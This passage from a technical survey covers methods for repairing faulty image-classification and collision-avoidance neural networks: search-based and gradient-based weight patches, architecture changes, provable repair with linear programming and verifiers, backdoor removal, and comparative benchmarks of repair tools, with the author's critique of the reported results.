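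2. It draws a group of candidate changes from a normal distribution with centre $m$, overall width $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$. The matrix describes which weights tend to move together.
3. It scores and ranks the candidates.
4. It moves $m$ towards the best ones and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$ so that the next group spreads further in the directions that worked.
5. It repeats this until it has used up a fixed number of evaluations, and applies the best change found.

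If the best candidates all raise weight A and lower weight B, the matrix records a negative link between the two, and more candidates in the next group combine these changes. These steps need no gradients, so the repair also works where gradients are unreliable or missing.

SHARPEN minimises a sum of four terms:

$$D(\delta) = w_1 \frac{L_{\text{property}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{property}}(0)} + w_2\, L_{\text{accuracy}}(\delta) + w_3 \frac{L_{\text{activation}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{activation}}(0)} + w_4\, \|\delta\|^2.$$

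The property term measures how badly the network violates the requirement. The accuracy term is the drop in accuracy on clean images, or zero if accuracy has not dropped. The activation term compares the neurons' outputs on faulty inputs with the original network's outputs on clean ones, and the last term keeps the changes small. As in CARE, a repair that causes as many errors on clean images as it corrects has no accuracy penalty.

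Sun and colleagues also tested how much the search algorithm matters. On five fairness problems, they replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which narrows the search to smaller and smaller boxes around good candidates, while adjusting the same neurons. On average, RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.40% and accuracy by 3.02%, while CMA-ES reduced them by 78.05% and 1.84%. The choice of neurons mattered far more. In one test against a planted attack, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 99.12% using its own selection of neurons and by 0.51% using neurons picked at random.

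### Gradient steps on the selected weights

I-Repair, which Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio published in 2022, dispenses with the population of candidates. It finds the neurons with the most influence on the errors and applies ordinary training steps to them alone:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \quad \text{for the selected weights only},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient shows at once which way to move every selected weight, so the method can handle more weights than a search that has to discover the directions by trial. But it can only follow the loss, and cannot directly count how many labels turn right or wrong.

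Sohn and colleagues tried a similar method as a baseline for Arachne. They trained only the weights that Arachne had selected, using the same images. The number of targeted errors hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the loss surface is too rough for gradient steps, while differential evolution can jump across the bumps. A step size that was too small would have produced the same result, so the experiment does not show that gradient methods fail in general. In the tests of SHARPEN, I-Repair instead changed the networks too much.

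### Removing a planted backdoor

Those tests concern backdoors, where the fault is an attack. The attacker labels every training picture that contains the trigger as one target class, and the network behaves normally until the trigger appears. A network for traffic signs might read every sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit of 20 km/h. The attack success rate is

$$\Pr\left[\,M(x) = t \mid x \text{ contains the trigger}\,\right],$$

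where $t$ is the attacker's target class. Sun and colleagues report that CARE lowered this rate from over 98% to under 1%.

To test SHARPEN, Sun and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger (a block of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image) in three networks. They used 1,000 test images for the repair and the rest of the test set to measure the attack afterwards. The table gives the relative change in attack success and in accuracy, averaged over the three triggers.

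| Network | CARE | I-Repair | SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, everyday pictures | −98% / −6% | −98% / −17% | −99% / −1% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −94% / −4% | −99% / −10% | −100% / +5% |
| VGG16, larger photographs | −1% / −2% | −91% / −44% | −92% / −5% |

CARE nearly matched SHARPEN on the two networks for small images, but it achieved almost nothing on the larger photographs, where it ran for more than eleven hours and SHARPEN took about three minutes. I-Repair removed most backdoors but also much of what the networks had learned. SHARPEN's gain in accuracy on the traffic signs probably comes from undoing damage from the attack, because the poisoned networks classified 86% to 88% of clean images correctly, while an unpoisoned network of the same design reached 98.98%.

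Some of SHARPEN's results were weaker than its averages. On the larger photographs, removing the pixel block lowered the network's accuracy by 11.3%, and the watermark still worked on about 13% of images after the repair. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can choose which sign to put a sticker on.

SHARPEN's lead over its rivals is also less certain than it looks. Its 10.56-point margin over INNER comes from the traffic-sign results. INNER's average there includes a 19.86% gain in accuracy for a network that started at 86.89%, which would bring it to an impossible 104%. Correcting this error would widen SHARPEN's lead over INNER, but the error makes the other reported figures harder to trust. On the remaining two networks, SHARPEN was 4.6 and 3.5 points ahead of the next-best method, a provable repair tool.

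A backdoor is an unusually convenient fault to repair because it has one cause and one wrong label, and anyone who knows the trigger can produce unlimited test cases by adding it to clean pictures. A learned confusion between pedestrians and riders has no such trigger, so success against backdoors is weak evidence that a method could repair that confusion. Backdoor removal matters more to a carmaker that retrains on pictures from outside sources, if someone discovers the trigger.

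SHARPEN worked equally well against images that an attacker has altered slightly. It reduced the success of such attacks by 95.00% and 99.80% on two networks, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues used one simple technique to create the images for both the repair and the test, so it is unclear how well the repaired networks would resist a different attack.

### Changing the structure of a block

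New weights cannot correct every fault. Sohn and colleagues do not expect Arachne to help if a network performs badly because its structure is unsuitable. *ArchRepair Block Level Architecture Oriented Repairing for Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a tool that changes the structure and weights together within one block, a group of neighbouring layers much smaller than the whole network. The tool locates the block that appears most vulnerable and looks for a better design for it.

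A choice between designs is normally all or nothing. A block can contain a convolution with a small grid of weights, one with a large grid, or a direct connection that skips the computation, and there is no gradient from one option to the next. ArchRepair relaxes the choice into a continuous one. In the usual form of this technique, which comes from the automated design of networks, the block computes all the options at once and blends their outputs:

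$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\beta_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta_{o'}}}\; o(x),$$

where each $o$ is one option and $\beta_o$ is an adjustable number that expresses the preference for it. If three options have the values 2, 1 and 0, they contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of the output. The $\beta$ values are now ordinary parameters, so gradient steps can adjust them together with the weights inside the options. At the end the designer keeps the option with the largest share and drops the others.

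Discarding options in the last step can undo some of the benefit, because the weights had adapted to output that included them. In the example, the discarded options supplied a third of that output. The finished block therefore usually needs further training. It may also run more slowly on the car's computer, whereas patching existing weights never slows the network.

Qi and colleagues report that ArchRepair improved accuracy and robustness and outperformed the repair tools available at the time. Those two measures do not show whether the repair made any previously correct predictions wrong. Every image passes through the altered block, so changing its structure can in principle affect any prediction.

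### Repairing the training program

Some faults lie in the network's overall design or its training settings, such as the step size, the loss function or the number of layers. Engineers fix these by correcting the program and training again. This section includes such repairs only because they change a small set of choices rather than the data. AutoTrainer monitors training for known symptoms, such as gradients that shrink to almost nothing, and applies a standard fix for each. General optimisers search for a combination of settings that gives better accuracy.

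*Repairing DNN Architecture* tested such tools on real mistakes by developers and on faults that the researchers had introduced into working programs. The baseline, a random search over settings, did about as well as the dedicated tools and sometimes better, but no method could repair the larger and more complicated networks. The random search result resembles the one for localisation, where several different corrections often worked as well as the known one. If many settings lead to an acceptable network, a random draw has a fair chance of finding one.

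In 2025, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also tested language models, which receive the training program and propose corrections to it. GPT-4, released in 2023, did best, and its repairs were 82% more effective than those of the second-best tool. Common mistakes in short training programs suit a language model, since its training data probably included many similar programs and their corrections. Newer models may do better, but the result does not show that a language model could choose settings for a carmaker's own large network.

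These methods all judge a repair by how well the newly trained network performs overall. That is reasonable for a program that never worked properly, but risky for a network already in use in cars, because training from scratch can change the answers for several percent of all images even with the same settings.

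## When can a repair be proved to meet its requirement?

The search tools described above test each candidate patch on a set of images, and passing those tests does not rule out an error on another image. Provable repair replaces the tests with a calculation. The engineer states the requirement as a specification, and the tool searches for weights that satisfy it for every input the specification covers. These may be a list of images or a continuous range of infinitely many inputs. Some tools can also prove that no weights in a given layer would satisfy the specification.

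Formal verification is older than provable repair and can prove that a finished network meets a specification, but it does not provide a way to fix a network that fails. Engineers could retrain the network and hope that the new version passes, as *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) puts it. Provable repair instead starts from the failed network's weights.

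### Repairing the last layer with linear programming

A ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. Inputs that produce the same combination of states form a linear region. A ReLU network divides its whole input space into these flat-sided regions.

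The output also depends linearly on the weights of the last layer. For a fixed image, the values that reach this layer do not depend on its weights, so each output is a sum of weights multiplied by known numbers. A requirement on the output then becomes a linear inequality in the weights. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear inequalities, can find the smallest change to the weights that satisfies all of them.

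Suppose that a network's output is the score for rider minus the score for pedestrian, and that the last layer computes it from two hidden values with the weights 1 and −1. An image of a rider produces the hidden values 1 and 2, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1 and the network reports a pedestrian. The engineer requires an output of at least 0.5. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes to the two weights, the task is

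$$\text{minimise } |\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1+\Delta_1)\cdot 1 + (-1+\Delta_2)\cdot 2 \geq 0.5.$$

The condition simplifies to $\Delta_1 + 2\Delta_2 \geq 1.5$. Changing the second weight has twice the effect because its hidden value is 2, so the repair with the smallest total change adds 0.75 to that weight and leaves the first unchanged.

We now add an image of a pedestrian with hidden values 0 and 1. The network's output for it is −1 and must stay at or below −0.5, but the repair just found would raise it to −0.25. This adds the inequality $\Delta_2 \leq 0.5$. The smallest repair now changes each weight by 0.5, which raises the total change from 0.75 to 1. The rider's output is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the pedestrian's is −0.5.

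Engineers can protect any correctly classified image in this way, whereas a repair guided by a fitness function might misclassify that image while fixing others. But each protected image narrows the choice of weights. If a third image with the hidden values 1 and 1 had to keep its output at or below 0, the condition $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \leq 0$ would contradict the other two. The solver would then prove that no change to this layer can satisfy all three.

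### Separating activation from value

Changing a weight in an earlier layer can switch neurons on or off, and the output then no longer changes linearly with the weight. The example network in the first section computes $-x + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for $x$ above zero. Doubling a weight in that network changed the output at $x = 0.75$ by switching on a neuron that had been off.

PRDNN, the tool by Sotoudeh and Thakur, avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy determines which neurons are on, and the other computes the output using those states. The copies start out identical, so the doubled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. PRDNN then changes a single layer of the second copy. In the example, the neuron stays off at $x = 0.75$ and the output remains −0.75.

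Since no neuron can switch, the output is exactly linear in the changed weights:

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ lists how strongly each weight in the layer affects the output for input $x$. The example network gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose it has to give between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the changes to the input weights of the second and third neurons, and $\Delta_4$ the change to the constant that the third neuron adds. The requirements are

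$$-1 \leq -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2 \leq -0.8, \qquad -0.2 \leq -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4 \leq 0.$$

The smallest total change that meets them is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$.

PRDNN can also repair a network over a whole polytope, which is a shape with flat sides, such as an interval, a polygon or a box. The tool cuts the polytope along the borders of the network's linear regions and repairs the network at the corners of the pieces, which it treats as a list of points. This is enough because the network is linear on each piece, so if its output is within the permitted limits at the corners, it is within them everywhere on the piece. For the range from 0.5 to 1.5, with a border at 1, the corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

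PRDNN counts $x = 1$ twice, once for each side, because the repaired function may jump there. If the doubled weight from the first section is in the second copy, the output is −1 just to the left of 1 and 0 just to the right. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) lists these jumps among the method's drawbacks. In a perception network, a tiny change in the image could then change a score abruptly.

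Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, reduced to nine classes, with 752 of the misleading photographs on which it did badly. PRDNN found a repair in seven of ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two versions of fine-tuning. This comparison somewhat favours PRDNN, because the researchers chose its best layer using the same set of about 500 photographs that they used to measure the drop in accuracy.

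The polytope repair experiment used a digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clear images and about 20% of foggy ones. Each polytope was a straight line from a clear digit to its foggy version, containing every degree of fog in between. PRDNN repaired every point on 100 such lines. On separate foggy digits, it raised accuracy from 19.5% to 65.5%. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5% and lost 3.2 points on clear digits, compared with 5.9 for PRDNN, but it gave no guarantee. With poorly chosen settings, fine-tuning lost more than 30 points. PRDNN needs no such settings, which is a practical advantage even when the proof is of little use.

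### Keeping the architecture

The new weights from PRDNN do not necessarily work in an ordinary network. In the point-repair example, the third neuron would switch on at $x = 0.5$ and the output would be −0.73, but it must be −0.8 or lower. One remedy is to add inequalities that keep every neuron in its original state at the chosen points. The smallest changes are then 0.6, 1.2 and −0.1, a total of 1.9 in absolute value, compared with 1.73 for PRDNN's repair. This repair produces an ordinary network, with no second copy of the weights.

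APRNN (Thakur and others, *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023) likewise changes only the weights. A carmaker could run a network repaired this way on the same hardware without extra memory or computing time, whereas PRDNN doubles the number of weights.

### Changing several layers

PRDNN looks for the smallest change to one layer, assuming that small changes preserve most of the network's other behaviour. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents a tool, 3M-DNN, that spreads the change over several layers to try to make it smaller still. The tool splits the network in two at a chosen layer and proposes new values for that layer's outputs. It then solves a single-layer repair problem for each part, so that the first part produces the proposed values and the second turns them into the correct label. It tries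 different values until its time runs out and keeps the smallest combined change. Every repair it returns is correct on the given images, but a smaller one may exist.

In the paper's toy network, correcting one input takes a total change of 2.21 if the repair modifies one layer and 2.11 if it modifies two. The two-layer repair sets a weight of 0.01 to zero, which removes a signal that the next layer would have amplified a thousandfold. It then changes one output weight by 2.1.

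The advantage of changing two layers instead of one almost disappeared on a digit classifier. Across 2,000 repairs of one image each, the largest change to any weight averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. Accuracy after repair was 93.97% with two layers and 93.94% with one. The single-layer repair usually took less than a minute, while 3M-DNN had a time limit of about 17 minutes.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. Fu and Li examined digit classifiers that an earlier tool by Goldberger and colleagues had repaired with minimal changes to the output layer. In one classifier, the tool changed the labels of 25 images, and accuracy on the test digits fell from 96.8% to 6.7%.

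### A patch that is active only near the fault

Fu and Li therefore limit the change in the network's outputs. Their tool, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network, which is active only in the linear region that contains the fault and in a thin border around it.

Fu and Li's example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must stay between 0 and 2. In one region the output is $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). REASSURE uses linear programming to find a linear correction $p(x)$ whose largest change to the output is as small as possible. The output at that corner has to fall by 1, so the largest change must be at least 1. The correction $p(x) = -f(x)/3$ changes the output by at most 1 and keeps it between 0 and 2 throughout the region. Fu and Li give a different correction, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which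 lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, below the allowed range. This looks like a slip in the example, because the method's inequalities would exclude that correction.

The correction must not affect the rest of the input space. REASSURE builds a support network $g(x)$ that equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 a short distance outside. The complete patch is

$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(p(x) + K g(x) - K\bigr) - \text{ReLU}\bigl(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\bigr),$$

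where $K$ is at least as large as $p(x)$ can become in either direction. Inside the region $g(x)$ is 1, so the terms with $K$ cancel and $p(x)$ remains. Where $g(x)$ is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive sum and the patch outputs zero. Fu and Li prove that if $g$ drops steeply enough, the patch changes nothing in regions that do not touch the repaired one. It also never makes a neighbouring region violate the specification if that region satisfied it before. PRDNN offers no comparable protection against regressions.

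Such a narrow patch may correct little beyond the given images. Fu and Li repaired errors that a digit classifier made on its 10,000-image test set. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% after they had repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 images. Correcting only those images would give the same figures. The patches thus behaved much like the lookup table described in the first section, although each also covers a small region around its image. The next camera frame of the same rider could easily lie in a different region.

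The patches also increase the network's size. On a small aircraft network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions, and each patch added 66 parameters on average. Together, the patches had nearly twice as many parameters as the original network.

For large networks, REASSURE can attach the patch to a late layer, where it may also correct images with similar features. The guarantee about distant inputs then holds only for the values in that layer, not for the images themselves. Fu and Li tested this on a ten-class version of the image classifier AlexNet. Repairing the network on 50 photographs lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while PRDNN lowered it to 68.9%. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses patches to repair violations of formal properties.

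### Finding counterexamples and retraining

PRDNN has to list the linear regions that a polytope crosses, and their number grows so quickly with the polytope's dimension that the tool handles only one- and two-dimensional polytopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran into this limit with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the most common test case for provable repair. It consists of 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five manoeuvres, such as "strong left".

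Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input space of one such network. The repair also corrected all but 290 of the 5,466 known violations outside the slices. They had to tighten the safety property because it allowed either of two manoeuvres, and a linear program cannot express an either-or condition.

Other tools can handle the whole input region because they do not list its parts. They search for a counterexample, change the network to remove it and search again, until a verifier proves that none is left. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) turns the specification into a function that is negative exactly where the network violates it. One ACAS Xu property requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" does not receive the highest score, which marks the least advisable option. For this property,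 the function is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". A general-purpose optimiser searches for the input at which this function is lowest.

SpecRepair then continues training with the loss

$$L(w) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\bigl(0,\, -s_i(w)\bigr),$$

where $s_i(w)$ is the value of the function at counterexample $i$. The added term is zero once the network handles that input correctly. Each penalty weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles whenever training has failed to remove its counterexample. The optimiser can miss violations, so a verifier checks the final network. If it finds another counterexample, training resumes.

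With a limit of three hours per case, SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. The repaired networks output the same manoeuvre as the originals for a median of 99.5% of random inputs. Another tool, nRepair, repaired 29 cases, but its networks matched the originals on only 87.6%. SpecRepair's 28 successes were all among the 33 cases that concerned the property about distant aircraft. It repaired none of the three cases with other specifications, one of which required a network to satisfy five properties at once.

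For images, the specification required the label to stay correct when each pixel value changes by up to 0.03. SpecRepair guaranteed this for each of 100 digits in separate repairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. When it repaired ten digits together, median accuracy fell to 93.1%, which is about 470 fewer of the 10,000 test images classified correctly than before repair. On a classifier of small everyday pictures, SpecRepair succeeded for 88 of 100 images. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%, presumably because the repair also continued the ordinary training.

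In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) find all the violations in a region of inputs at once. Three of them worked at Toyota's North American research centre. Their method follows the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, splitting the set in two wherever a neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. It then traces every forbidden output back to the inputs that cause it and retrains the network on representative examples. It repeats these steps until the network is provably safe and still performs well enough.

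A network with $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ sets, or more than $10^{90}$ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons. The actual number is far smaller, and Yang and colleagues use a quick estimate to discard sets that are certainly safe. They report that they repaired every network they tried with negligible loss of performance. Although Toyota was involved in the work, the networks controlled aircraft collision avoidance and a rocket landing, not driving.

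A verifier can also help choose the changes. After its second repair, the last layer in the worked example has the weights 1.5 and −0.5. If a change in brightness can shift each of the rider's hidden values by up to 0.1, the output lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the requirement of 0.5 no longer holds for the whole range. The first weight accounts for 0.15 of the possible drop of 0.2, and the second for 0.05. VeRe, a tool from 2024, uses such bounds to guide the repair.

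### Does the loop always end?

Removing one counterexample may create another, so a loop of search and retraining could in principle run forever. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows how this can happen even with a trivial model. The model outputs $\theta - x$, which must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The repair should keep $\theta$ as small as possible, so the correct answer is $\theta = 1$.

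If the verifier reports the worst violation, $x = 1$, the repair sets $\theta$ to 1 and is finished. But many verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Such a verifier might report 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2. Each time, the repair raises $\theta$ just enough to fix the reported violation, so $\theta$ never reaches 1/2.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and single neurons if the verifier always reports the worst violation, the specification is linear, and the inputs are bounded. The worst violation then lies at one of the finitely many corners of the set of permitted inputs. In a network with several layers, it can lie anywhere in that set and may move after every repair. If the inputs are unbounded, the loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether it always ends for networks with bounded inputs,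 which include all image classifiers because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

The theoretical weakness of verifiers that stop early caused no trouble in the experiments. On ACAS Xu and a digit classifier, these verifiers usually made repair faster, because finding the worst violation took longer than running the extra rounds. Repair was faster still when it started with a simple search, which can find violations but cannot prove their absence, and used the verifier only when the search found nothing more. Engineers still have to set a time limit, and if the repair loop reaches it, they have no proof.

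### Network sizes and times

The largest networks in these tests have proofs only for lists of images. Proofs for continuous ranges come from much smaller networks.

| Tool | Network | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | SqueezeNet, 727,626 parameters | 752 photographs | 8.5 minutes |
| PRDNN | Digits, 88,010 parameters | 100 lines from clear to foggy | 18 seconds to 11 minutes, depending on the layer |
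| PRDNN | ACAS Xu, 13,350 parameters | 10 two-dimensional slices | 21 seconds |
| REASSURE | Aircraft, about 3,000 parameters | 87 linear regions | 2.5 seconds |
| REASSURE | AlexNet version, about 60 million parameters | 50 photographs and their surroundings in a late layer | Not stated |
| 3M-DNN | Digits, about 18,000 weights | 1 or 2 images | Up to 17 minutes |
| SpecRepair | ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons | One property over all five inputs | 10 minutes (median) |
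| SpecRepair | Digits, 500 hidden neurons | Small variations of one image | 3 minutes (median) |
| SpecRepair | Small everyday pictures, four convolutional layers | Small variations of one image | 71 minutes (median) |

The times come from different computers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. All these tests date from 2021, and computers and verifiers have become faster since. Even with faster hardware, the main obstacle is that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 dimensions, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

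None of the networks in the table is a vision transformer, the design behind many newer image classifiers. Transformers multiply together values that each depend on the image, so they have no linear regions, and PRDNN's method of reducing a polytope to its corners does not apply to them. The last layer of a transformer classifier usually computes a weighted sum, so linear programming can still repair that layer at listed images, however complicated the earlier layers are. The proof for such a repair would cover only those images.

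### What a proof covers on the road

A proof covers only the inputs in the specification. For a camera network, engineers can specify a list of photographs, a line from a clear image to a foggy one, or small changes to the pixels of one image, but they cannot specify all pedestrians (see the section on requirements). In Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment, the repaired network was provably right on infinitely many images but still wrong on about a third of the foggy digits outside the specification. A provably repaired network could fail in the same way on a rider in real fog, which does not change an image along a straight line between two photographs.

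A repair that is proved to remove the failures can also cause regressions elsewhere, as the loss of 5.3 points on SqueezeNet shows. Engineers can add to the specification the cases where a regression would be most dangerous, such as every test image in which the old network recognised a pedestrian directly ahead of the car. The repair then cannot cause errors on these images, but it may still cause errors on similar images outside the specification.

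The aircraft results apply more directly to parts of a driving system that work with a few measured quantities, such as the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. A rule like "never accelerate when the gap is below 10 metres" defines a region over a handful of inputs, and a verifier can check the whole region. But the measurements may come from a perception network, and the proof does not show that they are correct.

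## How do the methods compare, and what do they break?

Most published results for repair tools come from the tools' creators, who used different networks, images and measures. You, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 developers from various fields for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025). Three members of that team later took part in the comparison of repair methods by You and colleagues, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. The comparison cites the interviews for two reasons why companies do not adopt repair methods. Practitioners distrust the reported results because the experiments are inconsistent and some used part of the test data for the repair. They also fear that a method designed to correct labels will damage other properties of the network.

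*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports interviews with four researchers, who said that existing tools mainly help with building and training a network and do little to explain why it fails. One researcher, who found that a network was bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, collected more such names and retrained it. The interviewees were also sceptical of a single tool that tests, debugs and repairs automatically, since each added function brings assumptions that new data may violate. All four worked in academic research, though one also had industry experience, so their views are weak evidence about carmakers.

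### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

You and colleagues began with the 36 methods they had collected. They dropped one as too old and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. That more than half of the methods failed this check gives practitioners another reason for caution. The remaining 16 comprised six whole-model, two layer-level and eight neuron-level methods. The researchers tested them on five image classifiers:

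| Images | Network | Layers | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| Everyday pictures (CIFAR10) | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| Everyday pictures, partly without colour (CIFAR10S) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

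Each dataset also had a repair set as large as its test set. Methods that needed extra images took them from the repair set. The researchers chose the best repaired network on a separate validation set and used the test set only for the final measurement. They ran every repair three times.

Sixteen methods on five networks make 80 combinations, of which 63 gave usable results. In ten of the others, the method did not suit the network or the data. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. Two more failed during the repair, and in the last five, accuracy fell by more than 10%, so You and colleagues classed the network as corrupted. The averages cover only the usable results:

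| Type of method | Usable results | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Neuron | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layer | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

Whole-model methods fixed about twice as many errors as the others and were the only group that raised accuracy on average, but they also produced all five corrupted networks. Leaving those networks out makes the group look safer than it is, because an engineer who picks a whole-model method does not know in advance whether it will ruin the network.

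The whole-model methods' lead may also come partly from additional data. Four of the six (HUDD, FSGMix, DeepRepair and HybridRepair) need extra images, whereas most neuron-level methods do not. None of the 16 methods compared is plain fine-tuning on the repair set, so the comparison does not show how much the methods add beyond the effect of more images.

The layer-level averages rest on six results from two tools, 3M-DNN and REASSURE. You et al. ran 3M-DNN in a reduced form that changes only one part of the network, because the full search took too long. PRDNN and APRNN, two of the main provable repair tools, were not among the 16. The averages are therefore weak evidence about provable repair in general.

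### Fixing more usually means breaking more

A method fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 usable results. Whole-model methods produced ten of these, and the other two groups produced one, out of 38 results.

Editable Training, a whole-model method that trains a network to make later corrections easier, shows the trade-off most clearly. It fixed 36.49% of the errors but turned 12.39% of the test images from right to wrong. These figures evidently come from CIFAR10S, because the method's only other usable result was on the digits, where it broke just 0.41%. The original network got 3,446 of the 10,000 CIFAR10S test images wrong, so the repair fixed about 1,257 images and broke about 1,239, leaving accuracy almost unchanged after 323 hours of computation.

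GenMuNN, a neuron-level method that makes small random changes to suspicious weights, is at the other extreme. It caused almost no regressions but fixed nothing on four of the five networks.

Only GenMuNN, VeRe and FSGMix never lowered accuracy. VeRe ran on only one network, where it fixed about half a percent of the errors. FSGMix is the most useful of the three because it ran on all five networks and fixed errors on each. But on ImageNet, FSGMix also introduced errors on 3.51% of the test images, or about 880, which the network had classified correctly before the repair. Accuracy did not fall because FSGMix corrected slightly more images than that.

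Running time also limits the choice of method. 3M-DNN took less than a minute on each network it could repair. Apricot, which trains 20 additional networks, took 227 hours on CIFAR10. On ImageNet, HUDD finished in about 12 hours, whereas I-Repair took more than 144.

### Are large networks harder to repair?

You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small networks. Apricot fixed more than 70% of the errors on the digits but only 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and it corrupted the ImageNet network. Arachne fixed about 24 of the 7,075 errors on ImageNet (0.34%), but it caused the network to misclassify about 28 images it had previously classified correctly.

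The size of the network may not be the only cause. Each network classified a different set of images, and the larger networks also had harder tasks. The repair rate also counts all kinds of errors together, whereas Arachne does best when all the failures are of one kind.

An earlier comparison keeps the size nearly constant. Song, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AIREPAIR*, presented a platform that converts networks between file formats, runs several repair tools on them and measures the results in the same way. They applied Apricot, DeepRepair and DL2, which trains networks to obey logical constraints, to the same design on two sets of everyday pictures. For ResNet34, accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

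| Tool | 10 classes (91.34% before repair) | 100 classes (44.16% before repair) |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot | −0.38 | +13.74 |
| DeepRepair | −1.27 | +21.42 |
| DL2 | +0.23 | +1.17 |

Both columns use the same network design, so the difference must come from the task or from how well the network had learned it. An accuracy of 44% is low for this design, so further training of any kind might have produced much of the gain. A carmaker's thoroughly trained perception network is more like the network in the first column, where the tools achieved little or did harm.

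Song et al. found no single best tool. They suggest trying direct changes to the weights first, then retraining, and then adding new structure. For large networks, the case that matters most for cars, they expect direct changes to fail because there are too many possible values to search. You et al. reach a similar conclusion, recommending fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair for large networks.

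### Robustness and fairness

A repair can also change how a network responds to images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. You et al. measured how often such attacks succeeded after each repair. Apricot and Editable Training reduced the success of attacks on the digit classifier by about 70% and 80%, respectively. HUDD made attacks more successful on all five networks, although it was among the best methods for accuracy. The researchers suspect that HUDD fits the network too closely to a small number of failures. After repair with INNER, 99.70% of attacks on the digit classifier succeeded.

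DeepRepair had a similar side effect in tests by Song and colleagues, who measured how often a network satisfied a logical constraint. The constraint required the network to give a group of related classes either a very high or a very low probability. On the ten-class images, DeepRepair lowered this rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. DL2 raised it by 5 to 10 points but usually lost some accuracy.

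For tasks where robustness has high priority, such as autonomous driving, You and colleagues recommend Apricot and Editable Training. This advice is hard to follow because both methods corrupted the ImageNet network, and Editable Training also corrupted two others. Engineers can also learn little from the attacks about fog or rain, which change an image differently.

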